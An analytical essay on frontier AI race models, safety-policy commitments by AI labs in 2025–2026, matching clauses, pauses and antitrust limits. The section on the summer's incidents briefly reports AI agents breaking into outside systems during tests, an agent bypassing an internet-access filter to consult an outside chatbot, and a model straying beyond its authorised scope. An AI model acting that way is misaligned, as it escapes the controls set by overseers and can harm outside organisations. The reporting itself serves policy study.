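*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, which seems to contradict the patent research. But the experiment could not have shown discouragement, because players could not save money by dropping out. They had to keep choosing until the game ended, and the unsafe option moved them one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff.

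A laggard that sees little chance of winning may cut its research budget but take more risks with what remains. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when their probability of winning was low. Such a laggard is worse for safeguards than one that quits, but outsiders who saw only its spending could mistake it for one that is quitting.

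### Whether pacing protects the firms in front

Some critics object that calls to pace the frontier, such as Amodei's, serve the companies making them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

The objection is sound against a speed limit that applies to everyone equally. If the leader and the laggard both move at the pace of safety from today, the leader stays ahead for as long as the limit lasts. The objection is much weaker against a rule that restrains only the firm in front. The next table compares calculated payoffs under the two rules, in multiples of the leader's current profit, for the main example with a lead of 0.1 and a risk of 0.9.

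| What happens | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.345 | 0.255 |
| Leader waits, then both race | 0.340 | 0.317 |
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.348 |
| Both pace from the start | 0.400 | 0.296 |

The common limit gives the leader its best outcome and leaves the laggard better off than a race would. The laggard does best if only the leader waits and both pace afterwards. A leader that proposes the common limit is therefore proposing the option that benefits it most, whatever its motives. If it offers to wait alone instead, its payoff falls by about 7% (from 0.400 to 0.370) and the laggard's rises by about 17%.

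Restraining the laggard also does nothing for safety in this model, because only the leading firm creates risk. That assumption is less plausible for real laggards, whose systems can also cause harm. In Gan's scenario, the follower accounts for 10 of the 29 percentage points of risk that remain after the leader pauses. A limit based on the safety threshold would address both concerns, because it would let a laggard advance to the threshold but no further.

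A leader would keep some advantages even after the laggard matched its capability. In the model, profit depends only on capability, so firms that tie are equal. A real leader would still have its customers, chips and staff, and it could spread the cost of audits over a larger business. Critics could reasonably accept that a leader-only pause closes the gap and still object to rules whose paperwork only large companies can afford.

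Sharing research is another way to equalise the firms. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that if each lab publishes its capability findings immediately, labs slow to the pace they would adopt under a common rule, because they all work from one shared frontier. But sharing can also help a rival outside the group catch up. In Gan's two-country scenario, halving the rate of diffusion gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up, and faster diffusion would have the opposite effect.

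Closing the gap also reduces safety. Armstrong and colleagues find the race most dangerous when rivals are close, and a follower similar to the leader can also catch up sooner after a secret restart. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, compared with 12 in the main example. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, no agreement between such rivals could begin, although one could at half that cost.

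## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The race models imply two predictions about real companies. A trailing developer should be the first to loosen its safeguards or refuse a joint slowdown, because it gains by breaking restraint and a leader usually doesn't. A leader should be more willing to hold back, but if a rival is close behind, it should accept restraint that could weaken its position only if the rival holds back too. Between April 2025 and early December 2026, the leading companies rewrote their policies, paused training and copied each other's promises, which provides a small record to compare with both predictions.

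### OpenAI's competitor clause and its critics

OpenAI published its competitor clause on 15 April 2025, just before its o3 model took the lead on Epoch AI's index.

Critics objected at once. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to human survival, said the race to the bottom was speeding up (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that anything it said about safety could change.

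The conditions attached to the clause address part of this criticism, since they stop OpenAI from adopting weaker safeguards than the rival it is responding to. The rest of the update better supports Marcus's wider complaint, because OpenAI loosened several rules there without pointing to any rival. It had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but it now allowed the release of "high" risk models with safeguards. It stopped testing models for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. According to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, it also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular use.

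The update also had defenders. Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework at all, and one outside researcher thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service because persuasion is hard to test for before release. The competitor clause accounted for little of the loosening that critics could already see.

A month later Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, introduced its ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that its newest models would help people make weapons. In announcing its later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says that the cost was reasonable and that other companies have since added similar filters, citing OpenAI's GPT-5. In this case the trailing developer added a safeguard first and the leader followed, which is the opposite of the first prediction.

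### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic was at or near the front by February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally and adopted the separate company plans and industry recommendations described earlier.

Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons, only one of which is about competition. The first is that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the uncertain results did not persuade them.

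Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness. Third, Anthropic thought the safeguards for its most capable future models might be impossible for one company to build. According to a RAND report it cites, the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

The collective action argument applies to the second reason and part of the third, but not to the first, because a rival's promise would not make a biological test any clearer. An industry-wide agreement might reduce the number of attackers to defend against, but it would not make unattainable security attainable. If every developer had adopted the old policy and kept to it, they might all have had to stop until governments helped them.

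Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, defends it more broadly by arguing that companies know too little about the future to choose binding promises well. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt strong pressure to conclude that none had. He does not think the company's judgments were unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

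Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the industry. In his view, some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Laggards in the race models are in the same position, since they gain from the leader's restraint and have no reason to reciprocate. He adds, however, that the party most likely to win a race can most credibly propose a draw. If so, a leader's offer of mutual restraint should carry more weight than a laggard's.

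He expects little from the lead and parity terms in Appendix A. Anthropic rarely knows how well its competitors protect their models or how capable their internal systems are, so a promise to pause whenever it lacked that evidence could require a large sacrifice and achieve nothing. He sees the terms mainly as a signal of the company's intentions and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

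### Objections to the rewrite

Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, collects the objections and many of the replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before needing it, and he agrees with Oliver Habryka, another critic, that the old policy was unworkable. They object because people had relied on the old policy.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its promises. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger replies that he was describing the policy's conditions and had not claimed they would never change. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, concedes that the company's early statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, that this reflected poor judgment,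 and that he was among the employees who acted poorly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments held only in a favourable environment. He thought the company had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy played some role in recruitment. On regulation, he said Anthropic meant to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. He also said that staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025.

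Anthropic issued two more versions of the old policy after January 2025, both with a promise to pause and the footnote about rivals. A competitor reading them could not have known that the company was already considering a replacement.

The old footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards only in response to a rival. Mowshowitz also objects that the company is now prepared to pass a threshold first unless others have committed to restraint. The lead term only partly answers this objection, because it lapses when a rival comes close. His description is nearly right for a leader with a narrow lead.

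Mowshowitz also fears that competition will become a universal excuse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that Anthropic would do as well as its rivals or better if all of them were transparently handling catastrophic risk well. Mowshowitz objects that this ties Anthropic's standard to the least responsible major rival. Kaplan's case depends on Anthropic adding no risk of its own, which is easier to argue for a company with a mid-ranked model than for the one with the most capable model.

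Mowshowitz expects the rewrite to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices and to encourage those that want to press on regardless. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replies that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of them. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports but was concerned that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

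Karnofsky had written that the political will for slowing AI down did not exist and that overreaching could do harm. A commenter named McInnis replied that a company that says incentives are forcing it to weaken its safeguards should campaign loudly to change those incentives. Seven months after the rewrite, Amodei began campaigning for a slower pace, which suggests that the criticism had some merit, although the events of the summer had also changed the politics.

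Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would ever pause for an extended period at substantial cost, and promised to admit he was wrong if it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, was more certain in his scepticism and could recall only one case in which someone at an AI company had kept a promise to be cautious once it became expensive. That was when Demis Hassabis accepted a lower offer in selling DeepMind to Google.

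### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its best released models were roughly level with Anthropic's, and it had not yet released Astra, a stronger model. The terms of the pause did not depend on what Anthropic or Google did.

Anthropic had also reported incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pause was partial, and again the company attributed it to its own failures.

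In another incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

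OpenAI was then first on Epoch AI's index, and its rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models while promising to slow down. Both companies replied that they meant to pace the work and had never planned to stop it.

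In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects no cooperation still gains by slowing down if the danger is high enough. The incidents may have raised the danger above that level for both companies, at least for a few weeks. A simpler explanation is that each had found a fault in its own security and needed time to fix it. Under either explanation, neither company needed a rival's promise to slow down.

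### The employees' letter

The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The personal comments published with it are in the signatories' own names and do not necessarily represent their companies.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They neither ask any company to slow down nor offer to slow their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, writes that the idea works only if carried out internationally and warns that a bad implementation could make matters worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms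 before the government gets involved.

People at companies in quite different positions signed the same letter, so it is not evidence that laggards refuse first. But signing committed them to little, since a laggard can support developing tools for a slowdown and still oppose a particular slowdown later.

### Amodei's proposal and the responses

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. Companies would embed outside evaluators from organisations such as METR and give them the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

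Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, but the second and third, which would be much more burdensome for it, depended on others. The models predict this kind of conditional restraint from a leader, although the public rankings put Anthropic level with OpenAI or slightly behind it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought Anthropic was winning commercially and asked whether a company in that position should set the pace for the others.

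The proposal also depends on a lead over China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. He later estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The slowdown he wanted would therefore use up the whole lead unless China slowed too, so the second step could not achieve his aim without some progress on the third.

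The responses came within hours, in this order:

- Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right".
- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the embedded evaluators.
- Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed work.

Altman was the only one who promised to copy a specific safeguard. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that he thought OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also said no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. OpenAI had a strong model and a recent security failure, so it had its own reasons to accept evaluators, but the timing suggests Anthropic's promise prompted the announcement.

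Musk's support was weaker than his first message implied. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. In the race models, withholding capabilities in this way would leave the speed of the race unchanged and make it harder to observe. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

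Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. A few days later, he implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the limits for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. Meta and Cohere were both behind the leading companies, so their reactions fit the first prediction. They also fit the calculation that a common speed limit gives the leader its best outcome and leaves the laggard behind, so a laggard can reject one without being careless about safety.

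David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was an attempt to have the rules written in their favour. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that this was hard because the two companies were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the proposal. Altman did make one commercial sacrifice, postponing OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026 while the company worked on safety.

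Amodei's second step soon had a weak counterpart in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, measures Amodei describes as similar to his embedded evaluators. Its signatories include both leaders and laggards, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so it lacks the outside enforcement that a laggard's promise needs most.

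### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company was probably the leading developer at the time, judging by public rankings, and had just sold shares to the public.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic would use the time to better protect its models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. The company also postponed general release of some models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of one while testing went on.

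The end of the delay depends on Anthropic's progress in safety, and Amodei attached no condition about rivals, so it differs from a delay under the lead term. It is also the best evidence in the record against the view that Anthropic would never make a sacrifice for safety. Whether it amounts to the extended pause in Mowshowitz's pledge is debatable. Six weeks is most of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top, but only about a ninth of the extra year that Amodei wanted the industry to gain.

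Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances its capabilities can help develop the next one, with safety research exempt. For a law that would also bind its rivals, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference is a rough measure of how far Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals doing the same. Part of the difference may be caution about a new procedure, but waiting puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when its competitors must wait too.

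Google did not slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents, so Anthropic's closest competitor in coding was still releasing models when Anthropic announced its delay. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

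Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Anthropic had urged its rivals to copy its measures, and judged Amodei's legislative proposals more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules aimed at a few large developers would let those developers write the rules and shut out everyone else. His objection resembles Gomez's complaint, but it doesn't apply to the delay itself, which restrained only Anthropic.

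Amodei also describes a way for restraint to spread without threats, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He thinks this works better for the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei admits the approach also works from second place, so it does not justify racing to stay in front.

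The history of the policies supports Mowshowitz on this. Anthropic adopted its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar ones, even though Anthropic was a laggard at the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 had a long lead on Epoch AI's index. METR was also promoting such policies, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

### How the two predictions fared

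The table lists the decisions by position and cause. The positions rest on public rankings, which leave out unreleased models.

| Date | Decision | Position | What set it off | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to loosen safeguards | About to take the lead | Update of its 2023 framework | Yes, if a rival releases first |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds ASL-3 protections | Behind | Uncertainty about its own models | No |
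| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | At or near the front | Unclear tests, slow governments, safeguards beyond one company | Partly |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | About level | Break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training | About level | Its own security incidents | No |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | About level | Faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in | No |
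| 12 September 2026 | OpenAI promises the same | About level | Anthropic's promise | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Ahead on one ranking | Another incident and internal tests | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Probably ahead | Precaution | No |

The first prediction fits the cases of loosening poorly. Both companies that weakened their published promises were at or near the front, and the clearest case of a trailing developer acting first was a tightening. One reason is that only a company that has made a promise can be seen to withdraw it, so a trailing developer with weak safeguards and no published policy would never appear in the table. The leads were also narrow, and when luck affects who wins, even a developer slightly ahead can gain from a small cut in safeguards.

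The prediction fits the refusals better, since Meta and Cohere, the developers that raised objections in September, both trailed the leaders. But these are only two cases, and Musk's company, which also trailed, gave at least verbal support.

Leading developers did offer conditional restraint, as the second prediction says, but mostly in proposals. The restraint they actually exercised was smaller and unconditional, and most of it followed an incident. The only safeguard that one company adopted in response to another's was access for evaluators. No rival's conduct was ever clearly the reason a pause began or ended, so the record provides little evidence about whether threatening to loosen safeguards deters anyone.

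It also rests largely on what the companies say about themselves. A company that needs time to fix a faulty model has a reason to call the delay a precaution, and outsiders could not check the claim. That is starting to change at Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October, which was after the August pause but in time to observe the November delay.

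None of the companies gave a matching clause as the reason for any decision in the table. Anthropic came closest in February, when it could have kept its old policy and invoked the footnote about rivals when needed. Karnofsky leaned against that course because he expected other developers to conclude that safety promises can be dropped once they become inconvenient. OpenAI's clause requires the company to acknowledge publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, so any use should be easy to notice. Anthropic's delay terms apply only to models that can automate AI research, and Amodei says that today's models cannot yet build their successors without people, so those terms have probably never been tested.

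## Drafting a clause that holds in both positions

No developer has publicly invoked a matching clause, so a drafter can test new wording only against the race models. Most of the tests below use the earlier case from Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without promises, the leader ends at a safety level of 0.4. If both developers start at full safety, the laggard gains 0.3 by undercutting the leader. The clause has to remove that incentive whether the company that adopts it is ahead or behind. Figures without a named source were calculated from the models' formulas.

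### Which rivals should count

OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets the company consider loosening its safeguards when any single rival's are weak. This protects it against the one competitor that might overtake it, but when there are many rivals, at least one will usually have weak safeguards. If each of five rivals independently has a 20% chance of weak safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 67%, so OpenAI could often consider loosening its own. If the clause required all five to have weak safeguards, the chance would be 0.03%, and OpenAI could not respond if only the rival most likely to overtake it were careless.

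In the race model, a laggard whose gap exceeds its enmity gains nothing by cutting safety, which is a reason to count only close rivals. If full precautions take 35 weeks longer than none, an enmity of 0.5 limits the count to rivals within about 17 weeks. With two rivals inside that limit, the chance that at least one is weak is 36%. The limit is approximate, since a distant laggard can still gain slightly from racing when luck affects who wins. The trigger should also count unreleased models, so that the leader can respond before a rival has finished.

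Duties to tighten safeguards need a different trigger. Anthropic's parity term, which requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, had a 33% chance of applying in the earlier example with five rivals. If strong evidence about three of the five were enough, the chance would be 94%. However, the company might then have to match the careful majority while a careless rival was close behind.

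### Safeguards that never loosen

Some safeguards should stay in place whatever rivals do. OpenAI's minimum safeguards change with its rival's, while Anthropic promises fixed protections against known chemical and biological weapons. A fixed minimum is a stronger commitment, but its effect on the race depends on which developer keeps it.

If only the leader has a safety floor, the laggard can overtake by setting its safety level just over 0.2 below it. If both have the same floor, the laggard can't go below it, so the leader can be 0.2 safer than the floor and still win. The table gives the winner's safety level.

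| Floor | Only the leader keeps it | Both keep it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 (leader wins) | 0.4 (leader wins) |
| 0.5 | 0.3 (laggard wins) | 0.7 (leader wins) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 (laggard wins) | 0.8 (leader wins) |
| 0.8 | 0.6 (laggard wins) | 1 (leader wins) |
| 1 | 0.8 (laggard wins) | 1 (leader wins) |

A moderate safety floor that binds only the leader can make the race more dangerous, because a riskier laggard wins. A leader that kept full safety alone would also lose, but the probability of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Its expected payoff would be 0.4 whether it raced or kept full safety. With a gap of only 0.05 between the developers, it would do much better by keeping full safety and losing (0.475) than by racing and winning (0.1). That result depends on moderate enmity, because at an enmity of 1 losing is worth nothing to the leader.

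The leader's threat to match the laggard's safety cuts can still work with a floor. Suppose the gap between them is 0.2 and the leader promises to match cuts down to the floor but no further. The laggard can then win by setting its safety just over 0.2 below the floor, but this is worth more than the 0.5 it gets at full safety only if the floor is above 0.7. If the gap is 0.05, the highest floor that preserves the threat is 0.55.

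A safety level is abstract, so the drafter still has to choose specific protections. Those that take little time and money belong in the floor, since dropping them adds risk and gains almost no time. Filters on requests for help with known weapons probably qualify. So do controls on AI agents during tests, because a failure there can hurt outsiders before anyone has won, as it did at Hugging Face. The strongest security for model weights is harder to include, since no company can yet provide it alone.

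### How the leader's wait ends

Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it no longer believes its lead is significant. A limit like this makes the promise easier to keep, but it also gives the company a reason to call its lead insignificant too early.

A duty that shrinks with the lead avoids a sudden end. Suppose a leader must work at half speed when it is seven weeks ahead, and may speed up in proportion as the lead shrinks, reaching full speed at a tie. If rivals keep their pace, the lead after *t* weeks is 7 × exp(−*t* ÷ 14). The leader gives up about four weeks of progress over 13 weeks and about six over 26. Disagreement over whether the lead is five weeks or six changes the permitted speed by only seven percentage points, whereas a one-week disagreement near a cutoff decides whether the duty applies at all.

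Neither version can delay the leader for longer than its lead, so a longer delay requires continued restraint after the developers are tied. A clause that then becomes a joint standard gives the leader a reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader one year ahead has enough reason to wait even if it thinks the standard has only about a 17% chance of holding.

In September, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could write a safeguard-matching clause. The companies are modelling it on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes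 Shape*. No Chinese developers are among the founders, and China Daily had already objected to Amodei's proposal because a framework without China would not be global, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### What the laggard owes on arrival

A duty that begins at a capability level, like those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires tests of only the developer's own model. A clause could instead define the trailing developer's duty by rank, but public rankings often aren't enough to determine who is ahead.

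A duty that starts only when a developer reaches a set threshold leaves the trailing developer free to catch up, which partly answers the complaint that joint pacing protects the companies in front. But the duty takes effect just when breaking it would put the trailing developer in front. That developer may also claim that it has not reached the threshold, so someone outside the company should decide whether it has.

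It also matters when the laggard starts building a safeguard. If the safeguard takes 13 weeks to build and the laggard starts on arrival, it must either stop for that long or go ahead unprotected. If it starts seven weeks before arrival, the safeguard will be only six weeks late. The leader can help by sharing its safeguards. If this cut the extra time for full precautions from 35 weeks to 13, a seven-week lead would become a gap of 0.54 (7/13). That is more than the laggard's enmity, so the laggard would no longer gain by undercutting.

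### Who checks, and what silence means

A developer that judges its rivals' safeguards will often lack information and may find it convenient to conclude that they are careless. Outside evaluators embedded in several companies could instead report whether each one meets its published safeguards. Their reports would not need to reveal a company's capabilities or plans, which would avoid the danger that close rivals race harder once they learn how close they are. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that companies can admit evaluators without coordinating with competitors.

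The running example requires evaluators to catch 75% of a laggard's cuts. Evaluators who caught 90% would be good enough for any gap above about 0.09, or roughly three weeks if full precautions take 35 weeks longer than none.

Missing evidence is harder to deal with. A clause that treats a competitor's silence as proof of weak safeguards may lead a leader to respond to a cut that never happened, while one that treats silence as proof of strong safeguards rewards secrecy. The better default is that the developer keeps its own safeguards until an outsider confirms a shortfall, and excludes silent companies from the benefits of any joint arrangement, such as shared safety tools.

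### Sharing the winner's gains

The measures so far limit the laggard's temptation to undercut. A drafter can also lower enmity by making losing less painful. The leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it is 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.2, the safety level rises to 1 and the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 0. The laggard's gain from undercutting is enmity minus the gap, so it also falls to 0, without any threat or monitoring.

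The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues add to the race model could have this effect. Under the clause, developers pledge a share *p* of their windfall profits. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how much worse a developer rates a donation than keeping the money, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge multiplies the winner's payoff by 1 − *pd* and enmity by (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

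If the leader would otherwise choose safety level *s*, the smallest pledge that produces full safety is (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ds*). The table applies this formula to the example, in which the leader gets 0.4 and the laggard 0.2 without a pledge.

| Donation enmity | Smallest pledge for full safety | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
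| 0.5 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The leader gains from the pledge only if donation enmity is at most 1 ÷ (1 + *s*), about 0.71 here. Bova and colleagues find that whenever a worthwhile pledge exists, the smallest pledge that gives full safety is best for the leader.

These figures assume that the developers know the gap. If they sign before a leader emerges, only a pledge of 100% guarantees full safety, because the gap might turn out to be tiny. In Bova and colleagues' typical two-firm case, firms would still accept a full pledge at a donation enmity of up to about 0.4. With five firms the limit rises to about 0.67, because the race without a pledge is so much more dangerous. Bova and colleagues find that firms are usually easier to persuade once they know each other's capabilities, but advise against waiting because an agreement takes time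 to arrange.

The result holds only if every competitor signs and the winner honours the pledge, but a company with such a system might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The prize must also be something a company can give away. A donation does little about enmity that comes from fear of a rival's values or power.

### Whom to bind first

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studied whether a few committed developers can change how the rest behave. It used Han and colleagues' race, in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and placed up to about 1,000 simulated developers on a network where each competed only with its neighbours. In some networks every developer had the same number of neighbours, while in others a few hubs had many more.

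When every developer had the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone competed with everyone. In networks with hubs, unsafe development became much less common in short races. A hub adds up its earnings from many contests, so it looks successful and its neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, most of the reduction in unsafe development disappeared.

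In short races where safety was better for everyone, making the best-connected developers permanently safe, starting with the largest hub, sharply raised safety. Converting further developers added less. In long races, hubs preferred unsafe work, but in most runs a single permanently safe hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everybody safe. This happened even where risk was low and faster development would have been better for everyone.

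The simulations offer limited lessons for real companies. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and nearly all compete directly, so they resemble the equal networks more than the ones with hubs. The best-connected company also need not be the most capable. Google, for instance, competes in many more markets than Anthropic. Every simulated developer was either always safe or always unsafe, so none could match a rival's safeguards.

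The race model gives another reason to be careful about who commits first. Binding only the leader does not change the laggard's gain of 0.3. The leader can still go first with terms that barely reduce its lead, such as outside evaluators. Terms that would reduce its lead more could take effect only once every nearby rival has adopted them, as in the windfall clause.

### What antitrust law allows

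American competition law treats a company that slows down alone much more leniently than several that agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, some agreements between competitors, including bare limits on output, are illegal per se, which means courts do not examine their actual effects. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harm. An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output, and if a court saw it as a bare one, a safety justification would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each set its own timetable.

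Courts may give little weight to safety even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitive bidding by engineers would endanger the public. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the case may stop agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

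Most of the experts in that collection oppose a special exemption, though many would welcome guidance. Officials take a similar view. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward offered to meet any developer that has a concern. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan.

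Such a letter offers limited protection, because private plaintiffs can still sue and the department can change its mind. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that the department relaunched the programme in July and a month later withdrew a letter from 1987. Under the White House Accord, signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this might work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. Because the accord has no legal force, it may not help much against a private lawsuit.

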